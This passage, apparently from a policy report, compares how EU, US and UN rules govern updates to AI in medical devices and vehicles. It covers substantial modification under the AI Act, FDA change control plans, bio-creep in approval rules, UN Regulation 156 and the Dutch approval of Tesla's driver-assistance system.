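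Under the AI Act, the answer depends mainly on the test results. If the new threshold gives the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms on the new scanner as on the old ones, the company can reasonably argue that compliance is unaffected. If either differs, the accuracy figures in the instructions no longer hold for that scanner, and the argument is much weaker. The company could have avoided the question by including new scanners and a range of thresholds in its plan.

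The hospital might also change the threshold on its own. If the new threshold is outside the settings the company assessed and the change is substantial, the hospital becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25 of the AI Act. Since the July 2026 amendment, that article has expressly required the original provider to share its technical documentation, tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for testing. Few hospitals will want a provider's duties, so most will ask the company to make the change.

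Extending the program to children is the clearest case. The company tested it on adults, and the extension changes both the intended purpose and the conditions for use. Mentioning children in the original plan would not have helped much without evidence on children, because the notified body would have had nothing to assess.

Suppose the program catches 94% of collapsed lungs in men and 86% in women. If men and women have equal numbers of cases, its overall sensitivity is 90%. The company then retrains it on a different mix of patients, a change the plan did not allow for. The new version catches 90% in both groups, so the gap between men and women disappears while overall sensitivity stays the same.

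The AI Act requires providers to examine their training data for bias and correct it, so on the strict reading the update affects compliance and needs a new assessment, even though it made the program fairer. CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include retraining that shifts accuracy between groups. A change in a diagnostic device's bias usually changes its accuracy for some patients, and this program now misses more collapsed lungs in men, so the update probably needs approval under the MDR as well.

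In a narrower set of cases, an update can affect bias without affecting clinical accuracy. For example, the company might replace some of its training images with a purchased set that does not record patients' ethnic origin. The new version may perform just as well in every group the company can measure, but the company can no longer properly check its training data for ethnic bias. That affects compliance with the AI Act's data rules, while a notified body applying the MDR might see no change in safety or performance.

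### The grace period for devices already on sale

Many devices will not face the AI Act's test in August 2028, because Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market. In June 2025, MDCG interpreted this exemption narrowly. Under the EU's general product rules, a company places each individual product on the market, not a type of product. A copy of the X-ray program sold after the start date would therefore have had to comply, even if hospitals were already using identical copies.

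Recital 39 of the European Union's July 2026 amendment replaces that interpretation with one based on "type and model", so one sale before the deadline protects all later copies. The article does not contain those words. Because the article is open to more than one reading, the recital can guide a court in interpreting it, but cannot override it.

The recital is less clear about what ends the exemption. It says that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but also that a "significant change" ends it, which suggests that small changes are allowed. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But whether a change is a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and an exempt device has never had that assessment under the AI Act. Its maker might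 have agreed a retraining plan with its notified body under the MDR, but neither law settles whether that plan would count.

Extending an exempt program to children would probably end the exemption, even if the company changed no code. Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design, but Recital 177 also mentions changes in intended purpose. Retraining the program to remove the difference between men and women might also end the exemption. The company would then have to comply fully with the AI Act because of an update it made to benefit patients.

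### How strong the reason to wait is

The MDR's transition created a similar incentive. When the MDR began to apply in 2021, manufacturers could keep selling devices certified under the older directives for a limited time, provided they did not significantly change the design or intended purpose. The EU first set the deadline for May 2024, then in 2023 extended it to December 2027 or December 2028 for most devices, depending on their risk class.

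This history is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how large it is. The authorities found it necessary to publish a flowchart and worked examples of which software changes would end the transition, and to revise them in 2023, so manufacturers were evidently weighing updates against the loss of their old certificates. But the guidance doesn't show how many improvements they postponed. The extension also benefited companies that had waited, and the AI Act's start date for medical devices has already moved by a year. A proposal to leave most of the regulation of medical AI to device law is pending, so manufacturers have some reason to expect that waiting will benefit them again.

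The incentive is probably strongest for updates that correct for drift. A new feature can attract customers, and the extra sales may cover the cost of complying with the AI Act, but retraining a program to restore its earlier performance brings in little new revenue. Among the American approvals that Wu and colleagues studied, far more updates added a task than retrained a model on new data, and the grace period could widen that difference in the EU.

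Other rules limit the effect. Under the MDR, a manufacturer that finds its device unsafe must correct it, so it can postpone only optional improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If public hospitals count as public authorities, which the Act does not make clear, a large part of the European market will be exempt for only two years. The exemption has no end date for a program sold only to private hospitals.

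The MDR's transition was also stricter about monitoring, which matters for drift. Manufacturers could keep their old designs, but they had to follow the MDR's new rules on monitoring and incident reporting from the day it began to apply. By contrast, the exemption in Article 111(2) of the AI Act covers monitoring duties too, for both manufacturers and the hospitals that use their products.

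## Approving future updates in advance: the US medical device plan

In the United States, the X-ray company could ask the FDA to approve its future retraining at the same time as the program itself. It would submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company doesn't have to apply again before releasing updates that comply with the plan.

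### The legal basis

Congress created the plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers the two main routes to market. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires the company to show directly that its device is safe and effective. Nearly all radiology AI takes the other route, 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA also accepts plans for devices that take the De Novo route, which is for new types of device that have no predicate.

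On any of these routes, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Section 515C removes that requirement for changes consistent with an authorised plan. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes. A device cleared under 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

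Section 515C also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A company seeking clearance for a new device must compare it with the version the FDA examined, as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a new device could get clearance by matching an update the FDA had never reviewed. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

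The section needed no further rules to take effect, as the FDA noted in a slide presentation. The agency authorised the first plan for an AI device in the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before it finished its guidance. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissues a December 2024 text with the same title. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it has to persuade the FDA that its own approach meets the law.

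Two developments in 2026 affected the plans without changing section 515C. In February, new rules based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect for manufacturers' quality systems. By April, the FDA had refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. An exemption would have let makers update these devices without a submission or a plan.

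### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. For example, the X-ray company might propose to retrain its program on newer images from the same kinds of scanner, support scanners from another manufacturer, or add a simple new input such as the patient's age. In the description, the company should also state how often it expects to update the program and whether a person or the software itself will make the updates. The FDA is therefore willing to consider systems that learn in use, though it suggests that companies set firm limits on what such a system can change by itself.

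The company must also specify whether every customer will get the same update. The guidance allows versions adapted to a single hospital if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. Under such a plan, the hospitals in Boston and Maryland that Wu and colleagues studied could each have kept the version that suited its own patients.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make and test each change:

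- Data management covers how the company will collect and label new images, and how it will keep test images separate from those used in training. Test images should generally come from different hospitals.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the work, such as a certain number of new images or a measured drift in the data.
- Performance evaluation covers the statistical tests and the results that a new version must achieve, both for the feature that changed and for any others the change might affect.
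- Update procedures cover how the company will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results.

The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias. The company should compare the original device with a version that includes only one change, repeat this for each change, and then consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, an update for a new scanner might be harmless by itself but work badly with a model retrained only on images from old scanners.

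### What a plan cannot cover

Every change must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA believes that changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and patients the device is for, though it makes exceptions for some changes, such as use with an additional device. It is hard to judge in advance whether a device will be safe for a new group, so a company could not use a plan to extend a program authorised for adults to children. But if the FDA had authorised the program for patients of all ages, a plan might let the company retrain it on more images of children and then make a specific claim about them.

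These limits rule out updates that add a new task, the most common kind in the study by Wu and colleagues. That may partly explain why so few devices have a plan.

### When an update fails its own tests

Suppose the plan requires the X-ray program to catch at least 90% of collapsed lungs, and a retrained version catches only 88%. The company should record the failure and keep the new version off the market. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as someone loading the wrong test images. The company can't simply lower the target to 88%, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission too.

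If the company wants to release the failed version, it will probably need FDA authorisation. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* says the August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires a submission. Releasing an update that departs from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

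The FDA does not see the test results before a successful update goes out. The company keeps them in its own records. If it later applies to make another change, the agency wants a summary of past updates but does not intend to review them again. Patients therefore depend on the quality of the protocol and on the company's honesty in applying it. A plan permits updates, such as retraining a model that drifts, but does not by itself oblige the company to make them.

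### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, or 16.7%, which is much higher than the 5.4% that Dabek and colleagues found for 2023 to 2025. The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 28 of Dabek and colleagues' 43 plans dated from 2024, only 15 would remain for 2023 and 2025, but the transparency review of radiology devices found 22 plans from 2025 in radiology alone.

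Inconsistent records may be one reason the counts differ. The reviewers found that the FDA's database and the device's own public summary disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans, and had to settle each case by hand. By any of these counts, a large majority of new AI devices have no plan, though the number of radiology devices with plans grew quickly after the FDA finalised its guidance.

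The radiology plans mostly permit retraining, support for more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. The public can't always learn much more than that. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues checked public summaries for four elements: the planned changes, the protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found that 90% of summaries listed the changes and 83% described the protocol, but only 72% covered all four elements. Most companies that described how they would notify users relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 30% planned to contact users directly. A radiologist who has used a program for two years may not reread the instructions after an update.

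None of the radiology summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Companies may leave trade secrets out of these summaries, so the plans themselves may contain such triggers. But a hospital choosing between two products cannot find out which one has a plan for responding to drift.

### An update to Fibresolve

In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised the lung program Fibresolve together with a plan for future updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a paper co-written by employees of Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, describes the change from version 1 to version 2.

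Version 1 used only CT scans to identify idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the scarring disease. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. The program then combines the two models' results. If the hospital hasn't measured a patient's forced vital capacity, the program uses version 1.

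Under the protocol, version 2 had to meet the original device's targets of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which meant showing with statistical confidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%.

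Version 2 passed, but the test did not show that it was better. The two versions disagreed on only about ten patients, and the gains were small enough to be due to chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions caught only 11.8% of cases, so the new inputs did not help with mild disease, the hardest to detect.

The choice of patients also limits what the test can show. Using the same 300 patients made the comparison fair, but their data came from studies that recruited between 2005 and 2018. A program could pass the test on this group every time while becoming less accurate in hospitals today. The FDA recommends that a protocol explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results reflect current patients. If a company tests many versions on the same group, it may also favour changes that happen to work well for that group.

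The 10-point margin is wide for a program that starts at 41%. A version that caught only 32% of cases could pass if the company tested enough patients. If the plan had no minimum and compared each version only with the one before, four updates could reduce sensitivity to almost nothing. The 30% minimum and a comparison with version 1 each prevent that.

### Bio-creep

This kind of gradual loss is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where researchers may test each new drug only against the most recent one. Suppose that each version of a program must be no worse than the last by more than a margin d. One approval can then lose up to d, and k approvals can lose up to k times d:

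accuracy after k approvals ≥ original accuracy − k × d

If the original accuracy is 0.90 and each update may score up to 0.02 below the previous version, five approved updates can lower accuracy to 0.90 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.80. The fifth update would then make twice as many mistakes as the original, even though every update passed its test.

This worst case requires every update to use the whole margin, but a company can make its product worse without meaning to. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, give the example of a company that simplifies its model or uses fewer measurements to save money. A company may also fit its model too closely to its training data, or train it on data that no longer represent its patients. The problem is worse for software than for drugs, because a company can produce new versions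 quickly and cheaply.

Feng and colleagues simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program and compared rules for approving them automatically. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity, specificity or both improved and neither fell by more than 5 percentage points.

Requiring each update to improve on the last version on at least one measure does not prevent bio-creep. In one simulation, each version was 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. After two updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower. After 16, both would be 10 points lower.

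The strictest rules compared each new version with every version approved so far and limited the number of mistakes expected over time. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable version, a company that submits 100 such versions will get about five approved by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the company an error allowance, set at an average of 0.2 bad approvals over 15 rounds. Each test used up part of the allowance, and the company got that part back as the rounds passed. A more generous variant let the company earn extra allowance by proving that a version was clearly better than an earlier benchmark.

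The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end of two simulations. In one, the proposed versions slowly got worse by trading one measure against the other. In the other, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between worsening and improving.

| Approval rule | Slow decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 |
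| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with all approved versions and limit errors | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each new version only with the last one allowed bio-creep in the simulation of slow decline. Comparing only with the original prevented bio-creep there but did badly in the other simulation, because once the program had improved, the company could replace it with a much worse version that still beat the original. The strict rule worked well in both simulations.

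The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version. In the earlier example, this would keep accuracy from falling below 0.88, however many updates were made. But it would not protect improvements. If the first update raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, later updates could lower it to 0.93, 0.91 and then 0.89 and still pass both comparisons. Under the strict rule, accuracy could not fall below 0.93. A company could get much of the same protection by raising its minimum target after each real improvement.

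Strict rules also delay good updates. When the simulated company retrained its model on a growing set of patients, sensitivity averaged 0.825 over the run under the strict rule and 0.922 when every update was accepted immediately. Sensitivity ended at about 0.95 in both cases, but under the strict rule patients would have had a less sensitive program in the meantime. The difference would be smaller for most real products, because the simulated model started with data on only 20 patients and so had unusually large early gains to make.

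The more serious limitation is drift, because the strict rule uses past data to predict which version will do better in future. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, the rule approved bad updates that looked good for a while, and the program ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 if the original had stayed in place. The method is least reliable when patients and conditions are changing quickly, which is when a company has most reason to retrain. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies approval rules for data that shift over time.

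Feng and colleagues suggest letting companies update automatically for a couple of years at a time, with a full review by human experts between those periods. Section 515C doesn't require such a review, set an expiry date for plans, or limit the number of updates, so the FDA would have to include these conditions in the plans it authorises.

### Using one plan in several countries

A company could probably write one technical document for both the FDA and the EU, because a good American plan would largely cover the description that the AI Act's exception for planned changes requires. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the American plan as the most developed model for this description. The company would still have to add the AI Act's own requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, and a notified body would have to accept the plan separately. The Commission's proposal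 to add change plans to the MDR would give the notified body a firmer legal basis for accepting it. Freyer and colleagues welcome that proposal in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, but note that such plans cover only changes a company can predict when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often can't predict theirs.

Regulators have begun to agree on what a good plan looks like. In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five joint principles, under which companies should define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. The UK regulator therefore supports advance approval, but the principles are not law and do not give British manufacturers the right that section 515C gives American ones. In June 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum was still developing its own approach to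 change plans. An FDA authorisation does not bind any other regulator, so a company that sells the X-ray program in three countries may have permission to release the same update in only one of them.

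## Vehicles: type approval, software updates and the AI Act's exclusion

Vehicle authorities in the EU approve a carmaker's procedure for handling changes, whereas the FDA can approve a list of future changes to a medical device. A carmaker with a certified procedure checks each update itself and returns to the authority only if the update affects something the authority approved. The AI Act adds very little to this, because EU vehicle approval law is listed in Section B of its Annex I.

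### How an authority approves a vehicle type

A carmaker needs type approval under Regulation (EU) 2018/858 before it can sell a new model in the EU. It applies to the approval authority of one member state and submits a technical file and sample vehicles. The authority, or a testing organisation it has designated, runs the tests. If the model passes, the authority issues a certificate that every other member state must accept. The carmaker then declares for each car it builds that the car matches the approved type. The certificate for a car comes from a public authority, whereas the one for the X-ray program usually comes from a private notified body.

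The same system covers parts and functions. The Dutch authority, the RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars to have safety functions such as automatic emergency braking and drowsiness warnings. Much of the technical detail comes from UN regulations, which governments negotiate in Geneva and the EU then applies as its own law.

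If the carmaker later changes anything recorded in the approval, it must tell the authority, which can revise the paperwork without new tests, extend the approval after further tests or a change to the certificate, or require a new approval.

### One update under UN Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) applies type approval to software. It covers updates sent over the air and, as the software firm itemis points out, those a workshop installs by cable.

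Suppose a carmaker retrains the camera model behind its emergency braking so that it recognises cyclists better at night, and wants to send the new version to 200,000 cars. The carmaker must already hold a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. An authority issues the certificate after an audit, and it is valid for up to three years. The procedures must let the carmaker identify every software version in its cars, work out which systems depend on one another, and confirm that an update is compatible with each car that will receive it.

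The carmaker then has to decide whether the update affects any approved system. Regulation 156 requires it to consider whether the technical file needs changing, whether the old test results still apply to the car, and whether the update adds or alters a function. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker asks the authority for an extension. If not, it records its reasoning and releases the update.

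| Step | Who decides | What the authority sees |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the update procedures | The authority | The procedures and evidence that the carmaker follows them |
| Checking whether an update affects an approval | The carmaker | Nothing at the time, but it can ask for the records |
| Extending the approval, if needed | The authority | A description of the change and any new test results |
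| Changing the software identification number | The carmaker, after an extension or new approval | The new number, which it can compare with the number in a car |
| Installing the update | The carmaker | Records of which cars were due to receive it, on request |

The software identification number, or RXSWIN, represents all the software that matters to one approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so emergency braking in cars, which comes under Regulation 152, would have an R152SWIN. An inspector can read the number from the car and check it against the approval. But the carmaker only has to change the number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the same number may be running differently trained models.

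During installation, the car must verify that the update is genuine. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The carmaker must also tell the user what the update changes.

These rules work well for a change that someone can describe, such as a higher top speed for a parking function, but they are harder to apply to retraining. The approval tests for emergency braking use a small set of standard targets and speeds, so a retrained model might pass every test and still react later than the old one to a cyclist towing a trailer. The carmaker could reasonably conclude either that the old approval still covers the car, because every approved characteristic is the same, or that the old test results no longer count, because they came from a different model. Regulation 156 has no threshold for deciding between these views. By contrast, an American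 change plan for a medical device includes the results that each new version must achieve.

Governments have not agreed on how far to trust one another's audits. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, several delegations in a UN working party opposed automatic recognition of certificates for management systems, while industry representatives described cases where it could help. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* shows that experts were also still asking when a carmaker must assign identification numbers for updates to cars already on the road.

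Updates also reach cars already on the road, which their owners may have altered. An approval authority can test an update on the approved car, but not on every altered version. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), decided that most cars receiving a new driver-assistance system as an update would not need an inspection, because the approval authority had already assessed the car with the system installed. It was still considering cars with modifications such as unusual tyre sizes or lowered suspension.

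Regulation 156 also applies only when the carmaker prepares an update, so it would not cover an unchanged braking model that fails to recognise electric scooters as they become common.

### What exclusion from the AI Act removes

The braking model is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. But because vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I, the Act doesn't require the carmaker to check whether retraining the model is a substantial modification, or to have a plan for future changes.

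Two articles of the AI Act require the Commission to take the technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 "into account" for AI safety components in vehicles. Article 107 amends Regulation 2018/858 and applies when the Commission updates the list of technical rules that vehicles must meet. Article 109 amends only the article on automated vehicles in Regulation 2019/2144.

The instruction has three weaknesses. First, the Commission must take the technical requirements into account but need not include them, so it could consider the AI Act's rules on training data and decide that vehicles don't need them. Second, the technical requirements don't include the duties on monitoring and incident reports in Articles 72 and 73, which the new rules for machinery must reflect, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. Third, governments write many of the important rules as UN regulations,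 and the instruction doesn't govern what they include. The Commission's duty under Article 107 arises only when it adds such a regulation to the EU's list.

The July 2026 amendment added the "taken into account" wording to seven more articles of the aviation regulation but made no such change to the two vehicle regulations. As of early December 2026, no EU vehicle act appears to have incorporated the AI Act's requirements.

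For the braking model, the main practical loss from the exclusion is probably the checks on training data. The carmaker doesn't have to check its images for biases such as too few wheelchair users, and a braking test with standard dummies might never reveal that gap. How much monitoring is lost depends on the function, because the newer rules on driving automation have their own reporting duties.

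### Machine learning in the rules on driving automation

Three sets of rules apply to vehicles that steer themselves. UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver must take over when alerted. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles and robotaxis.

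None of these regulations requires or forbids a particular kind of software. The EUR-Lex text of Regulation 171 describes its provisions as "technologically neutral". A carmaker may therefore use machine learning if the system passes the tests and the authority accepts the carmaker's safety documentation. Regulations 157 and 2022/1426 also require the carmaker to have procedures for finding safety problems once cars are on the road and for updating the cars to fix them.

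The rules appear neither to address nor to ban learning in use, but in practice it would be very difficult to approve for a driving function. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. If each car adjusted its own steering model after every trip, there would be no package to assess and no version number to record. The software identification number would soon refer to software that no longer existed in any car, and the carmaker could not verify which versions its approved systems contain, as it must be able to do. A carmaker can still collect driving data from its cars, retrain the model centrally and release one new version to all of them, which fits the rules much better.

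Learned systems can still be hard to assess under neutrally worded rules. The older rules treat a car as a set of separate functions, such as lane keeping and lane changing, and set tests for each. Some newer systems use a single neural network that turns camera images into steering and speed commands. Traficom says that current legislation does not fully apply to such an "end-to-end system", and that the Dutch approval of Tesla's system contains individual exemptions for that reason.

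A draft of new UN rules for automated driving passed its technical stage in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026), and governments planned the final vote for June. New UN regulations take effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies countries of them, so these rules do not yet apply. The draft relies heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. This may suit learned systems better than a fixed list of tests, because the maker has to explain why its evidence also covers situations that nobody tested.

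### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but has to watch the road and remains responsible. The Next Web (2026) reports that the approved software was version 2026.3.6.

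The system did not fully comply with Regulation 171, so Tesla used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which lets an authority approve new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is provisional at first and valid only in the country that granted it, though other member states may recognise it. The Commission can extend it to the whole EU only with the support of at least 15 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

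The RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. It reports over 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, and it used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It then attached conditions:

- Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver keeps ignoring warnings, the system becomes unavailable for a time.
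- Tesla must check any significant software update with the RDW beforehand, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026).
- Tesla must report on the system's performance every month, where the usual rule is once a year.

The second condition goes further than Regulation 156, under which the carmaker decides alone whether to involve the authority. But the RDW's public explanations don't define "significant", so it's unclear whether a retrained network with the same menus and functions would qualify.

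Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence behind the approval. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given the RDW self-published safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval. The RDW replied that it had checked how Tesla collected its data and had not relied on Tesla's figures alone. It said it had compared test cars that had the system to recent Teslas that did not. That comparison may be too favourable if Tesla's own trained drivers were in the test cars, as they were in Finland, because ordinary owners may supervise less carefully. The road-safety group ETSC had already asked the RDW to publish its evidence (*Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*). The RDW says the law on commercially sensitive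 information limits what it can release.

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to the RDW. That is only 600 kilometres per car, and at Western Europe's rate of very roughly five road deaths per billion kilometres, the whole distance would produce about 0.1 deaths. The record is reassuring about frequent failures but too short to show much yet about rare, fatal ones. In late November, the RDW said it had still not needed to intervene over a relevant incident, as TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports.

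The approved system has already changed. In April, drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. On 3 November, the RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this margin to 10%, or 88 km/h on the same road, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The margin now also returns to zero each time the car starts. Two weeks later, the RDW accepted further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026).

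According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), the RDW assessed the November change and found that it would not harm the way the system drove. The RDW concluded that the existing approval still covered the system and needed no amendment, and informed the nine other member states that had recognised the approval by then. If the approval needed no extension, Regulation 156 did not require a new identification number. An inspector who reads that number may therefore be unable to tell a car limited to 10% from one that still allows 50%.

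Most of the pressure to lower the margin came from other governments. Sweden and France had objected to it, and Germany had offered its vote if Tesla reduced the margin to 10% and changed the name. The first authority had examined the system for 18 months and accepted a margin that others considered unsafe. A second review, by countries whose votes Tesla needed, led to the margin's removal. Ordinary type approvals have no such second review because other member states must accept them from the start.

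Traficom's questions show what a second authority can add. Traficom views the system positively overall and says it often makes safer decisions than a human. But it asked whether a driver with their hands off the wheel can grab it quickly enough when it is already turning, and how the system overtakes on Finnish roads where bends and hills block the view. It also noted that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it wasn't trained for. A system tested mostly in one country could be less reliable elsewhere, as the chest X-ray models were when researchers moved them between hospitals.

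The member states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that twelve now recognise the Dutch approval, but that the Commission has said the system needs further technical changes first. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. If it passes, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other carmakers could use the same rules.

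### A recall by software update in the United States

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards and do not need type approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. A carmaker can normally release a new version of a driver-assistance system without a regulator's prior approval. As RDW notes, the European and American versions of Tesla's software also differ, so results from one cannot simply be applied to the other.

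The largest recall of this kind followed crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the update remotely, so owners did not have to visit a garage. It added more prominent alerts and further checks on when drivers could use automatic steering.

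In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and drivers could reverse part of the remedy. It had taken 28 months for Tesla to agree to the recall, which then quickly reached a large number of cars. Nobody outside the company had to show that the new version solved the problem before it was released.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because their software could make them pass stopped school buses. It had already finished installing a correction in November. This speed is the main advantage of the American approach, since a manufacturer can make an unsafe car safer without waiting for an authority's permission. But Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. A company may be unable to tell from its own tests whether it has removed a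 fault from a learned system or only made it rarer.

The two approaches differ less for later updates than for the first approval. Under Regulation 156, a European carmaker can also release a correction at once if it decides that the correction affects no approval. The RDW saw Tesla's changes in advance because it had made that a condition of an exceptional approval. For an ordinary braking system, an EU authority may learn about a poor update much as NHTSA does, from crash reports.

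### Cabin assistants and driver-monitoring cameras

Some AI in cars remains subject to the AI Act, because the Section B exclusion covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). A voice assistant that finds restaurants is not a safety component, so the AI Act's transparency rules apply to it as they would to a website chatbot. Its provider must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Vehicle law barely regulates the assistant's answers, and neither it nor the AI Act clearly requires anyone to test whether an update to the underlying language model makes the assistant give bad advice about a warning light.

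Suppose a later update lets the assistant raise the car's speed when the driver says "go faster". A misunderstanding could now cause a crash, so the assistant has probably become a safety component. If so, the exclusion covers it, and the AI Act's transparency rules no longer apply to it, even though the update made it more dangerous. The carmaker has to assess the new function under Regulation 156, but Article 109 doesn't require the Commission to consider the AI Act's requirements for it, because that article concerns automated vehicles.

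Driver-monitoring cameras are harder to classify because the same camera can serve several purposes. If it warns a driver who is falling asleep, it is a safety component and the exclusion applies. The AI Act's recitals also exclude fatigue detection from emotion recognition. If the software uses the driver's face to detect anger or stress and adjust the music, it is probably emotion recognition, which Annex III lists as high-risk. If a delivery company uses the images to score its drivers' performance, the system comes under the employment part of Annex III.

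A carmaker could add any of these uses by a software update, without changing the camera. Under Regulation 156, the carmaker might correctly conclude that driver scoring does not affect any vehicle approval and release the update without contacting the authority. Under the AI Act, the same update would create a high-risk system that needs its own conformity assessment from December 2027. If one model both warns the driver and scores them, it is unclear whether the exclusion covers the whole model or only the warning.

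Retraining such a shared model could also affect how the car drives. Traficom describes the driver's attention and intervention as the main way to control risk in Tesla's system. If a new version of the camera software were better at scoring drivers but worse at detecting when someone in sunglasses had closed their eyes, the driving system would be less safe even though its own software had not changed. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to identify such dependencies between systems. The carmaker is then responsible for testing for them and deciding whether the authority needs to know.

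## Banks: model risk rules and AI law applied to the same model

A bank that scores loan applications doesn't sell the score, so it needs no product approval. It builds or buys the model, has its own staff check it, and answers to a supervisor who may examine the model later. American supervisors have guidance on validating, approving and monitoring models, a process known as model risk management. In the EU, the AI Act adds requirements when a bank scores people for loans, and further rules apply if the bank also uses the score to calculate how much capital it must hold.

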